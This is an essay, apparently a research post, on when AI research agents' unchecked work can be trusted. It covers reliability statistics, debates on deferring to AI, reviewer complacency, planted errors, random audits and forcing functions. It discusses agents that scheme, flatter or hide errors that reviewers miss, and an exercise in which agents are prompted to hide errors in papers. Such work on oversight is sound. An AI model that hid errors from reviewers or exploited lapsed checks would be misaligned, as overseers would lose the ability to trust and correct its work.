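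How much of this applies to alignment research depends on how low the error rate has to be. Under the earlier calculation, checking for a mistake that would waste 2 million hours is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 1 in 400,000. By the rule of three, showing that an agent is below this threshold would take 1.2 million checked results with no errors. The checks alone would take 4.8 million hours, more than twice the time the mistake would waste.

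Butler and Finelli identify an exception. If a system acts only once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could run enough tests in 16 days. A developer also approves new models only occasionally, but nobody can produce millions of realistic safety assessments with known answers, or run one in a tenth of a second.

Regulators have responded by limiting how much reliability anyone may claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. If a plant needs better protection, its designers must get it from something other than the software. The certification guidance for airliners gave up on numerical targets for software errors and relied on good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*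 reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

### Adding what people already know

Assessors always know something about a new system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. An assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible error rates, and updates it as results come in. Few people can justify a whole prior, though. They might have grounds to be 80% confident that an agent's error rate is at most 0.1%, but no idea how to divide the other 20% among the higher rates.

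Conservative Bayesian inference is designed for this situation. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the assessor has that 80% confidence and wants to know whether the error rate is below 1%. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 0.1%, the worst of the good rates. It puts the remaining 20% just above 1%, where an unacceptable agent has the best chance of producing a clean record. After n clean results, confidence that the rate is acceptable is:

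(0.8 × 0.999^n) / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n)

This reaches 91% after 100 results and 95% after 173. The rule of three would require about 300. Stronger prior knowledge saves more work, and weak knowledge saves none:

| Initial confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1% | Clean results needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Knowledge of how an agent was built can legitimately supplement its track record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, mention the quality of the development process, the expertise of the team, and successful operation elsewhere. For a research agent, it would help to know whether training rewarded correct answers or answers that people liked, since approval-based training can teach a model to produce errors that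 people miss.

But the initial 80% needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini warn that people have often made very strong claims for their favourite ways of writing software, usually with little evidence. A developer could choose a generous starting figure and then need hardly any clean results. Salako and Muhammad also stress that the method is cautious only relative to the stated beliefs and the chosen statistical model. It finds the worst answer consistent with both, and offers no protection if either is wrong.

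### When a perfect record becomes suspicious

Those modelling assumptions usually include independence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if an assessor has any suspicion that successes tend to cluster, a long run of them can eventually reduce confidence in the system. A small example makes this apparent paradox fairly intuitive.

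Suppose there is a 75% chance that the agent is good, with an error rate of 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it is poor, with an error rate of 5%. In both cases, reviewers would catch any error. In the remaining 5% of cases, the agent is poor but makes only errors that reviewers cannot see, so its record will always be perfect.

| Clean results in a row | Chance that the agent is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
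| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 43% |

The first 100 results without a visible error nearly rule out a poor agent whose errors reviewers can see, so confidence rises. After that, a continued lack of errors becomes a reason for doubt. Even a good agent should make about three visible errors in 3,000 results, so if reviewers find none, the most likely reason is that they cannot see the agent's errors. Salako and Zhao mention the same kinds of explanation for software, such as tests that are too easy or a faulty procedure for recognising failures.

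If reviewers had found exactly one error in the 3,000 results, they could be almost certain that the agent was good, because finding it would show that their checks worked. Salako and Zhao likewise found cases where a few failures justify more confidence than none. A reviewer should therefore be wary of a record that seems too good, and a developer has a strong reason to measure the catch rate instead of guessing it.

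The decline does not happen if the system might be perfect. Salako and Zhao consider a simple reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults at all. Clean tests can then never reduce confidence, but confidence levels off. If the assessor also has a 10% suspicion that the outcomes cluster, Salako and Zhao's formula gives a ceiling of about 87.5%, however long testing continues. They do not think anyone can expect perfection from the machine-learning software in self-driving cars, and surely no one can expect it from an agent that does open-ended research.

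### The case for trusting agents sooner

People trust one another on far less evidence than the calculations above would require. A university judges a new researcher on a few papers, some references and perhaps an interview, without asking for 3,000 perfectly checked results.

Employers trust a human researcher's track record partly because they already know a lot about people. Someone who designs good experiments can usually interpret them as well, because researchers learn both skills together. An AI agent's skills may not be linked in this way, so its success at one task is weaker evidence about another. Some of the trust in human researchers is probably also undeserved, given how many mistakes get through peer review.

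The post on training AI to do alignment research makes a stronger version of this argument. It says that developers are no worse off using agents than people if the agents mostly work in earnest and are no more sycophantic than the people they replace. One commenter objected that the real worry is work so subtly bad that people struggle to tell it from good work. The author replied that agents trained to look for subtle problems should find them about as well as people can.

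It is right to compare agents with people, and a developer would be foolish to reject an agent with a 3% error rate in favour of a person with a 5% one. But equal error rates do not mean equal risk, because copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. If 100 researchers each had an independent 3% chance of misunderstanding a crucial assumption, it would be very unlikely that even ten of them did. With 100 copies of one agent, the chance that they all did could be close to 3%. Human researchers aren't independent either, so the real difference is smaller, but it is still a good reason to hold an agent that does most of a field's work to a higher standard than one new colleague.

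Delay is perhaps the best argument for trusting agents sooner. Collecting 3,000 checked results would take a team of twelve about half a year, and by then the developer may have a new model whose record starts almost from nothing. Capabilities research would continue in the meantime. A developer that used agents freely to make models more powerful, but refused to use them for safety until they had a flawless record, could end up with less safety research and a more dangerous model.

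However, developers can use an agent's work and still check it. Another commenter on the same post guessed that agents able to complete week-long tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety work five to ten times if they were cheap and fast enough. A critic doubted this, because researchers often need to understand the details of an experiment to learn from it, and would lose time to the agents' mistakes. Neither had data, but even a much smaller speed-up would be worth having, and a developer could get it while people still checked the results that matter.

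### What a record can support

Aircraft makers cannot collect enough evidence before certification to predict how a whole fleet will perform over its lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that at first they need enough confidence only for the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the first six months. If those fly without failure, that experience supports confidence in a larger fleet for a further period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative Bayesian bounds and limits the risk while evidence is scarce.

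A reviewer can reasonably check an agent's next few results more lightly if it has a long, clean record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with 1,000 clean results has about a 99% chance of producing ten more. Lighter checks are reasonable only if the new work is similar and an error would do little harm and would be likely to come to light before much depended on it. In the earlier example, where a missed flaw meant 200 lost hours, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 2.5%. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, about 150 clean, independent results would be enough to show that the rate is lower. Reviewers could then check only a sample and spend most of their time elsewhere.

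Approving Agent N+1 is a different kind of decision because there are few or no earlier cases like it, the developer may be unable to reverse it, and the first sign of a mistake could be the harm itself. It also depends on many results at once. Suppose the overall safety assessment depends on ten results, all from an agent with 1,000 earlier independent results in which reviewers found no errors. Even if reviewers catch every error, the agent's error rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean about a 3% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. If reviewers caught only 30% of errors, the chance could be nearly 10%. To reduce it, people have to examine those ten results themselves.

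## When, if ever, should people stop checking?

People can examine ten results by hand, but not everything that a large workforce of agents produces. At some point, a developer will rely on work that nobody checks, whether it decides to or drifts into it.

Deference means relying on AI work that people no longer check in substance. Ryan Greenblatt discusses how to do this in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Under full deference, AI agents do virtually all the work of building safer successors, deal with dangers from outside the company and make the strategic decisions, so people would be in trouble if the agents were badly misaligned. Under partial deference, people rely on agents in some areas that are hard to check and still do the work themselves in others. A developer can also defer on particular tasks, trusting what agents produce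 while limiting what they can do along the way.

People may soon have to decide whether to stop checking. Lermen quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of that year. Both work for companies that sell AI, which is a reason to treat their forecasts with some caution.

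### What agents would have to show

In his 2025 argument for "passing the buck", Joshua Clymer asks whether handing a task to agents would be safer than keeping human oversight, not how safe either would be in absolute terms. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and wear each other out with false alarms, so removing them could sometimes reduce the risk. Clymer requires the agents to be more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters for the task. They must also be more trustworthy, by which he means that their behaviour in tests is a good guide to their behaviour in real use.

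Clymer models the capability tests on hiring. Experts interview the agents, then work with them for several months and notice how much they themselves still contribute and how often they just accept the agents' suggestions. The second measure is poor if reviewers may be complacent, because people who have stopped thinking also accept nearly every suggestion. For long projects, Clymer relies on testing whether agents can rediscover research left out of their training data. He expects these tests to be expensive, so developers could run only a few.

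Clymer then reasons that agents that behave well in tests, and are not faking it, will probably behave well on similar work. He thinks it would be odd for their behaviour to change suddenly unless something intelligent caused it. If the agents are not scheming, the argument depends mostly on how similar the tests are to the real work. Clymer admits that developers may be unable to test agents on anything like the whole task, which could involve years of human effort.

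One critic offered a counterexample that involves no deceit. A kind, well-behaved musician who took charge of the economy might make disastrous choices even if their kindness was real, because the job needs skills that a musician's life never tests. Clymer answered that developers must separately show that the agents are as skilled as top human experts. That answer is reasonable, but it relies more on capability tests, which people can run only where they can recognise good work.

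### From work people can grade to work they can't

Yudkowsky asked Clymer to imagine a charitable foundation that wrongly believed in 2020 that advanced AI was decades away. The foundation runs an essay contest to find out what it has got wrong, but its judges keep giving the prize to people who argue that the danger is even smaller than the judges thought. An agent trained on the judges' verdicts would learn to reassure them. Yudkowsky said his own research institute would have the same problem, so better-informed judges do not solve it.

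In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer replies by proposing to reward agents for improving their beliefs rather than for holding the right ones. Graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and score how an agent responds to evidence and whether it notices important uncertainties. Several agents, each trained slightly differently, would then debate important questions, such as whether to deploy a model. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who nudge a stone already sliding towards the target.

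The agents would still have to move from questions that people can grade to questions that people can't. Clymer hopes they can do it in many small steps. At each step, they would test one another on slightly harder work and fix whatever had gone wrong before continuing. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a gentle push, but says he doesn't know whether the comparison holds in practice.

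A small calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose each step introduces five flaws into the agents' judgement, and at the end of each step they find and repair 80% of all the flaws present, old and new. The number left over settles at 1.25, since:

(1.25 + 5) × 0.2 = 1.25

If the agents can repair the flaws that each step introduces, the process stays stable however many steps there are. But if one of the five flaws introduced at each step is of a kind that none of the agents can recognise, it never gets repaired, and after 20 steps there are 20 such flaws.

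Clymer recognizes part of this danger and requires that the agents' alignment failures be no more correlated with one another than with people's. Otherwise, a persuasive bad idea could spread through a population of copies, with no human overseer left to object. The same requirement seems necessary for honest errors, but different models' forecasting errors are strongly correlated, which suggests that the requirement will be hard to meet.

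Greenblatt also worries about moving from work that people can grade to work that they can't. The Redwood Research post suggests that developers could train agents under deliberately weak supervision, or only on short tasks, then give them harder tasks that stronger supervisors can still grade. Ideally, the results would form a curve showing how the quality of the work changes with its difficulty, its length and the supervision used in training. Developers could then extend the curve to estimate the quality of work that nobody can grade.

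His other tests include rediscovering known results in a field such as string theory. Agents could also try to reproduce conceptual research that safety organisations have done but never published, which is perhaps most like the work that will be hardest to check. They could also do a long trial run. If they were going to work alone for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work.

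Somebody would have to judge those four years of work, though, and Greenblatt regards this as the main difficulty. Checking messy conceptual research may take people about as long as doing it. On some philosophical questions, more effort may not help, because there is no known way to get a highly accurate answer. A developer that keeps adjusting its training until the tests look good may end up with agents that are good only at the tests. Some actions, such as building a smarter successor, are too dangerous to test. Greenblatt expects the tests to help improve agents but not to give much assurance. He thinks the process would probably be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months.

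The curve is the most promising of these ideas because it at least tests whether success on easier work carries over to harder work. But the part that matters most covers tasks that nobody can grade, so nobody could confirm it. A smooth line through the gradable tasks would be decent evidence about the rest, as it is in other sciences, until agents reached a kind of problem that all the earlier supervisors would have gotten wrong in the same way.

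### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith would put off this leap for as long as possible. He hopes AI agents will improve the evaluation of conceptual work, but he would start them on empirical research, which people can evaluate fairly well. The agents would look for ways to help people judge an answer. They would also study the process that produced it, including how agents' behaviour carries over from tasks with strong evaluation to tasks with weak evaluation. Carlsmith is unsure how much AI can help people judge answers. He finds it hard to imagine average online workers successfully judging new research in string theory, even with AI assistance.

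Since his plan stops short of hand-off, people can keep checking. How much supervision to keep would depend on whether the added safety justifies slowing the work. If developers never manage to build expert-level agents that are safe to use, weaker ones could at least produce evidence of how dangerous the situation is, which might help persuade people to slow down.

Starting with research that is easier to evaluate is sensible, and it gives developers more time to learn. But it means the agents will have a long record of successes just before their work becomes harder to evaluate. Carlsmith lists "fostering complacency" among the practical concerns about using AI for AI safety.

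His plan also needs people, at some point, to accept an AI-assisted evaluation that they could not have made alone. Taken to its limit, Yudkowsky's objection implies that automating the evaluation of alignment is unsafe in principle. As with AI monitors, something has to evaluate the evaluator, and if that is another AI system, it needs evaluating too. The chain must end either with people, whose judgement was the original problem, or with a system that nobody has evaluated.

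The argument is partly right, but people can be the final check without judging every answer. They can test an evaluator on questions whose answers they already know, as many of Carlsmith's proposed experiments would do. The objection would also rule out relying on human experts, since nobody has verified their judgement on the hardest conceptual questions. That goes too far, because a developer has to rely on somebody.

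Reviewer complacency is a much more convincing argument against deploying the next model on an AI evaluator's approval alone than against using AI to search for errors. People can often confirm a flaw that an evaluator reports, but not its conclusion that there are none. Developers could therefore automate much of the search for errors long before it would be safe to automate the approval.

### Handing over in a hurry

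Greenblatt thinks that full deference in a rush would pose huge risks, and he would much rather have more time. But he thinks it is probably the best strategy available to a developer that can't get it. In the Redwood Research post, he says that on the default path, somewhat more of the risk comes from agents that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from agents that scheme.

He would decide when to hand over by comparing the benefit of more preparation with the benefit of giving the agents more time. Suppose that deference today has a 30% chance of failing, and that three more months of preparation would reduce this to 20%. Each month of waiting also carries a 2% chance of a disaster from outside, such as a rival's unsafe model. The total risk of waiting is then:

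1 − 0.98^3 × 0.80 ≈ 25%

This is less than 30%, so the developer should wait. Now suppose that, three months later, another six months of work would reduce the 20% only to 18%. The total risk of waiting would be:

1 − 0.98^6 × 0.82 ≈ 27%

The developer should now hand over, even though it expects a one in five chance of failure. The figures are invented, and Greenblatt says he is very uncertain how anyone would estimate the real ones. But the example shows that it can be reasonable to stop checking even when doing so is unsafe.

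Greenblatt would hand over to agents only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because less capable agents are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. They would also be fast enough, since people will need months to prepare for the handover, and after that it matters little whether the agents work 20 or 500 times faster than people. He suggests that a reasonable target is agents that have about the skill and judgement of the best human safety researchers and that genuinely try to do good work even when nobody can check it.

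They would not have to be perfect, because their job would include making the next agents better and wiser than themselves. Greenblatt calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". If a developer gets agents into this basin, he guesses that they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a little lead time, perhaps a month. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but admits that it may be very hard to get into.

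A company's board or a regulator could reduce the danger of a hasty handover by requiring the developer to stop at near-handover, when agents do nearly all the research but people still understand it well enough to take it back. By then, agents would have a long record of success, but much of it would be on work that was easier to check, so people could easily be most confident when that record is least relevant. The developer would have to show why the next kind of work is similar enough to the last for that record to count as evidence.

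Greenblatt has almost the opposite worry. He expects companies to delay the handover because it sounds frightening, while they continue to train more powerful models. A rule that delayed only the handover could make this worse, because people would remain nominally in charge of agents they understood less and less. To be useful, the rule would also have to delay the next increase in capability.

### A decision or a habit?

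Clymer describes a researcher whose agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day. The researcher still has to press "approve" before each deployment, but cannot keep up and would not notice fake safety results. Even 100 reviewers working eight hours a day would have less than five minutes for each task. By Clymer's definition, this developer may already have passed the buck, even if its procedures require human approval.

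A developer whose reviewers have become complacent looks much like one that carefully decided to stop checking. In both companies, agents work without effective checks and have excellent track records. Those records can't be used to tell the companies apart, because a record also improves when checking gets worse. A developer can only tell which situation it is in by looking at what people knew before the checks stopped.

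A developer that followed Clymer would have test results from before the handover, on tasks similar to those it handed over, and a comparison with how well people did on the same tests. If it followed Greenblatt, it would have estimates of the risks of deferring and of waiting, even if both were uncomfortably high. If it followed Carlsmith, it would have evidence that the new evaluation methods had worked on questions with known answers. People would also still be supervising under Carlsmith's plan, so the developer should be able to point to cases where they intervened and changed the outcome. The fact that nothing has gone wrong does not provide any of this evidence.

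If reviewers still sign every report but spend less time on each one every month, the checks have probably lapsed without anyone deciding to end them. A team that had deliberately stopped checking would have little reason to keep collecting signatures.

However, a company can write a justification afterwards, and Clymer's comparative standard makes this easy. Suppose that AI reviewers catch 40% of flaws and attentive human reviewers would catch 60%, but the company's own reviewers have become complacent and catch only 20%. Replacing them with AI would double the catch rate, but the AI would still catch a third fewer flaws than attentive people would. If the company compares the AI only with its current reviewers, its case for handing over gets stronger as those reviewers get worse.

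It is better to compare handing over with the best human checking the company could realistically restore. Sometimes that will be no better than its current checking, perhaps because there is too much work or the work is too hard, and then handing over may be a real improvement. But the company can't know this until it has tried to restore its checks. Greenblatt's calculation has the same weakness, since a few more months of preparation will seem to achieve very little if the people doing it have already stopped checking.

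There may also be no honest record to examine. The Redwood Research post warns that companies may deny deferring to their AI agents at all, partly because it sounds alarming. A company that denies this can also deny that its agents need to be good enough to work unchecked, and its review process would still look intact to outsiders.

A deliberate decision to stop checking can also include a plan for reversing it. Greenblatt would have the agents track how well deference is going and bring people back if that seems better than the alternatives. This could work well for problems the agents notice, but it would do little about an honest error they all share. The decision would therefore also need a trigger for human review that does not depend on the agents' assessment.

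### One task at a time

A decision to stop checking is easiest to confuse with a habit of not checking when a developer defers to AI task by task. If people are supposed to check everything, leaving a report unopened breaks the rules. Under full deference, nobody is supposed to open it. Under task-by-task deference, a manager can't tell whether an unopened report breaks the rules without knowing exactly which kinds of work the company has decided to trust.

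The work can also change while its name stays the same. For example, a developer might run careful tests and then stop checking the code that agents write for standard honesty experiments. This is a crisp task, and the decision may be sound. Six months later, the same code also filters out transcripts that are too ambiguous to count. Choosing which transcripts to exclude is a fuzzy judgement that could change the experiment's result. The reviewers still don't open the files, because the company stopped checking "experiment code" and nobody has reconsidered that decision for the new task.

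Sound decisions can also add up to something that nobody decided. Suppose that a developer divides its research into 20 kinds of task and stops checking one of them each month, always after good tests. After 18 months, people check only two. If a conclusion depends on one result from each of the other 18, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

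1 − 0.99^18 ≈ 17%

People accepted a 1% risk 18 times without ever comparing the combined 17% risk with the benefits of full deference. The people who check the last two tasks may work very carefully and still find none of the errors in the other tasks.

Commercial pressure makes this kind of gradual handover likely. Agents can be useful long before they are fit to work unchecked. A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* noted that agents can speed up research without being fully competitive with people, but must be fully competitive before people can defer to them. It is easy to mistake a useful agent for one that can work unchecked, especially when checking is what slows the work down. Greenblatt thinks that a company that defers to agents wherever it is profitable, while still scaling up its models, is already taking most of the risk of full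 deference. It would gain much less of the safety benefit, because the safety work that is hardest to check may not be profitable to hand over.

For each kind of task that people no longer check, a developer can ask when they stopped and what they knew at the time. If the developer can give a date and point to tests on comparable work, somebody decided to stop, though the decision may have been wrong. If reviewers gradually opened fewer files as they found fewer errors, the checks lapsed without a decision, even if no harm has resulted. A decision to stop covers only the model and the work that people tested. When either changes, somebody has to decide again, or people will be skipping the checks out of habit.

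## Which practices keep reviewers attentive?

A developer that keeps human reviewers also has to keep them attentive. After hundreds of sound reports, reviewers find it hard to read the next one as if it might be wrong, and telling them to be careful does little. Several practices might do more, but the evidence for them is uneven and they all take time.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a flaw that somebody deliberately inserts into material before reviewers check it. Because the locations of these flaws are known, the share that reviewers find directly measures their catch rate, which an ordinary track record cannot do.

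Planted errors also let a developer estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose a team checks 400 reports, 20 of which contain a planted error. The reviewers find 12 of the 20, a catch rate of 60%, and they also find 9 real errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the number of real errors is about:

9 / 0.60 = 15

So they have probably missed 6.

This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted errors. A team that finds 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate from 36% to 81%, at 95% confidence. The number of real errors could then be from 11 to 25, and the number missed from 2 to 16. Planting more errors would narrow these ranges.

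They would not help if real errors are harder to find than planted ones. The reviewers' 9 discoveries would then mean something quite different:

| Catch rate for real errors | Real errors in total | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 45% | 20 | 11 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 15% | 60 | 51 |

Real errors are probably harder to catch than planted ones. People can plant only the flaws they can think of, and reviewers are likely to think of the same ones. Training for human approval also tends to leave in place the errors that people overlook. If agents make mistakes unlike human ones, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a team could catch every planted error and still miss most of the real ones. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate of 6 as a minimum.

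Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could produce more realistic flaws. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in research papers, and another team, with help from agents, would try to find them. The developer would learn which kinds of review miss which kinds of error. Errors that an agent hides on purpose may still differ from those it makes by accident, so adding unintentional errors from the agents' earlier work would be useful.

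Planted errors are also meant to keep flaws from becoming so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. If 0.5% of reports are flawed, a reviewer who checks eight a week will see a flawed one about every six months. If another 5% contain planted errors, the reviewer will see a planted error about every two and a half weeks.

### False bombs at the airport

Airports have used planted threats for many years. Software adds X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fake. Airports do this partly because people are worse at detecting things that seldom appear, and real bombs almost never appear in bags.

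*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of records from 728 screeners at a European airport. Software added a false threat to 2.9% of bags, for a total of about 1.2 million planted images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images did better in these tests, and their odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score.

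This is good evidence that planted errors can distinguish attentive checkers from inattentive ones, but the scores overstated how well screeners performed. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items in the covert tests and a higher share of the planted images. Some of the gap may come from how difficult the testers made the covert tests, but Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who finds 90% of planted images would find 90% of real threats. A screener who scores 90% but finds only 79% of real threats misses more than twice as many as the score suggests.

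Unrealistic images are a likely cause. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners judged about a third of the planted images at one airport to be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. A planted flaw in a research report could be just as conspicuous if, for example, somebody changed a number in a table but not in the text.

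Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or began to recognise the images. As scores approached 90%, the test distinguished less reliably between screeners. A minimally reliable ranking required about 93 images per person in the first half-year and 189 in the last. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that represents the threats screeners are supposed to find. Similarly, a research developer would need to keep inventing new flaws and retire the ones that everybody catches.

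Research reviewers see far fewer cases than screeners, who each saw an average of 345 planted images every six months. If 5% of reports contained a planted error and each report took 4 hours to check, a reviewer would need about four years of full-time work to see 100 planted errors. Planted errors can therefore measure a research team's catch rate but will seldom measure one member's reliably, and ranking reviewers by a handful of them would mostly reward luck.

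Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In research, this would encourage reviewers to look for signs of tampering in a report instead of asking whether its conclusion was true. A team also has to count how often reviewers reject sound reports, which the airport's software could not measure properly.

A more basic limitation of the airport study is that every screener saw planted images, so it cannot show whether the images made people more attentive to real threats. Planting could even make people less careful. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the software reports that it contains no planted image. A reviewer who finds a planted flaw could similarly relax and miss a real one in the same report, so somebody should recheck the original version, without the planted flaw.

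### The fake signal at LIGO

The best-known scientific example tested a whole research process at once. LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. By 2010, nobody had directly detected one. The two collaborations agreed to let a few members secretly add fake signals to the data, or add none, and keep a record of what they had done in a sealed envelope.

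The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes a test in which scientists analysed a fake signal without knowing it was fake. The strong signal appeared on 16 September 2010 and seemed to come from two dense objects merging. The scientists alerted partner telescopes, looked for faults in the instruments and calculated that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee reviewed the work, and everyone voted to publish. They learned that the signal was fake in March 2011, when somebody opened an envelope containing the answer in front of 300 people.

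Their vote was correct, because the signal looked just like a real one and the test was meant to show whether they would find it and analyse it properly. The main error was in the test itself. The injection team had used old software with two bugs, which made the fake signal look like a different kind of merger in a different part of the sky. Anyone who plants errors in research should expect to make mistakes too, and should have a colleague check each planted error.

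One success in one attempt is weak evidence about a catch rate, since by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with a rate as low as 5%. A full-scale exercise is more useful for finding where a process breaks down. In an earlier LIGO run, described in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), a data-quality filter removed a fake signal from the final list of events because the ground had been shaking at one of the sites. The scientists had planned to search the rejected data for significant events, but they learned the details of the fake first, so nobody could tell whether that search would have found the signal unaided. An AI system that filters results before people see them could discard something important in the same way, and a planted error would reveal this only if somebody inserted it before the filter.

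Planted signals also changed how the scientists thought about real ones. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe two temptations, to stay up all night working on a Nobel Prize or to dismiss the event as a probable fake and get some sleep. The speaker considered this the method's genius, because the possibility of a fake gave scientists a reason to doubt whatever they believed. But the strain was considerable, and a participant writing in Nautilus recalled working as hard as ever while wondering whether it was "all a big joke". Reviewers who suspect that a serious flaw is only a test may also be slow to raise the alarm, so they must treat every flaw as real until somebody tells them otherwise.

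The most cautionary case is a fake signal that stayed in LIGO's data for 18 years with no record that it was fake. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, searched the old data with modern software and found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars in June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a convincing signal less than once in a billion years. Then they found traces of the same signal in a channel that operators had used to move one of the detector's mirrors, which showed that it had been injected.

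A forgotten planted error could do more harm in automated research, because other agents might build on it within hours. Whoever plants an error should first enter it in a register that reviewers and research agents cannot read. After the review, that person has to restore the correct version and confirm that no later work used the flawed one. The developer should also check the register before making an overall safety assessment.

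### Random deep audits

A deep audit re-examines one result in full, including its code, data and reasoning. Selecting results at random keeps the agents and the reviewers' habits from influencing which ones are audited. Because the audits catch real errors, they also avoid the main weakness of planted errors.

Suppose that 2% of results are flawed and an audit catches 70% of flaws. Each audit then has a 1.4% chance of finding one, and the chance that 100 audits find at least one is:

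1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.7)^100 ≈ 76%

If only 0.1% of results are flawed, the chance of finding at least one flaw falls to about 7%, and raising it to 95% would take about 4,300 audits.

Random audits can therefore show that an error rate is high or has risen, and they can test the estimate from planted errors. In the earlier example, reviewers approved 371 real reports, of which about 6 should be flawed. If auditors re-examined 100 of them, they should find about one flaw. If they found four, the number missed would be closer to 21, which would mean reviewers were catching only 30% of real errors instead of 60%. If the original estimate were right, auditors would find four or more flaws only about 3% of the time, so the developer would have good reason to think its planted errors were too easy to catch.

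Random audits are a poor way to find one decisive error. Suppose that exactly one of 500 results is flawed, the overall safety assessment depends on it, and auditors who examine it have a 70% chance of catching the flaw. If they choose ten results at random, they have a 2% chance of including the flawed one and a 1.4% chance of catching the flaw. If the developer knows which ten results the assessment depends on and audits all of them, the chance of catching it is 70%, fifty times higher for the same amount of work.

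Each result that other work depends on therefore needs its own audit, even when the random audits look good. This works only if the list of such results is right, and the list has to include widely used metrics and assumptions that no single report defends. Auditors can share the reviewers' blind spots, so someone with different expertise should do a second audit.

The case for random audits rests mostly on arithmetic. Audits probably also make ordinary reviewers more careful, since reviewers know a colleague may reopen any report they approve. The baggage and LIGO studies did not test this effect.

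### Judging before seeing the answer

Another way to keep reviewers thinking is to make them reach a conclusion before they see the agent's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts the habit of accepting an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

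In cases the AI got wrong, people without AI help found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation found it 8% of the time. The forcing steps raised this to 27% and reduced the share who copied the AI's mistake from 64% to 48%, without lowering overall accuracy. This is a large improvement for a small change, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's answer. The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than waiting.

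AI advice can also sway experts who have already formed their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate alone and then another with an AI recommendation. In the second, they gave their first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's advice, and time pressure increased the weight they gave the AI. The dermatologists in the earlier study had also answered first, yet they abandoned a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the AI contradicted it.

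A written first judgement is still valuable as a record. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when a person and an AI system agree, the agreement alone does not show whether the person relied on the system or reached the same view independently. With a first judgement, a developer can calculate how far the reviewer moved. For a numerical estimate, the usual measure is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

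Suppose a reviewer looks at the raw results and estimates that a training method reduces lying by 10 points. The agent reports 20, and the reviewer settles on 18. The reviewer has moved 8 of the 10 points toward the agent's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.8. If a team's average weight rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over a few months while the team catches a smaller share of planted errors, the reviewers are probably deferring too much. A high weight alone is weak evidence of this, because the agent may be right.

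Reviewers should also be able to answer "I can't tell" in their first judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice are less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This may be the most worrying effect for research review, because a reviewer who admits that they cannot evaluate an experiment gives the developer a reason to find another expert or a better test. Reading the agent's confident conclusion first may keep the reviewer from admitting this.

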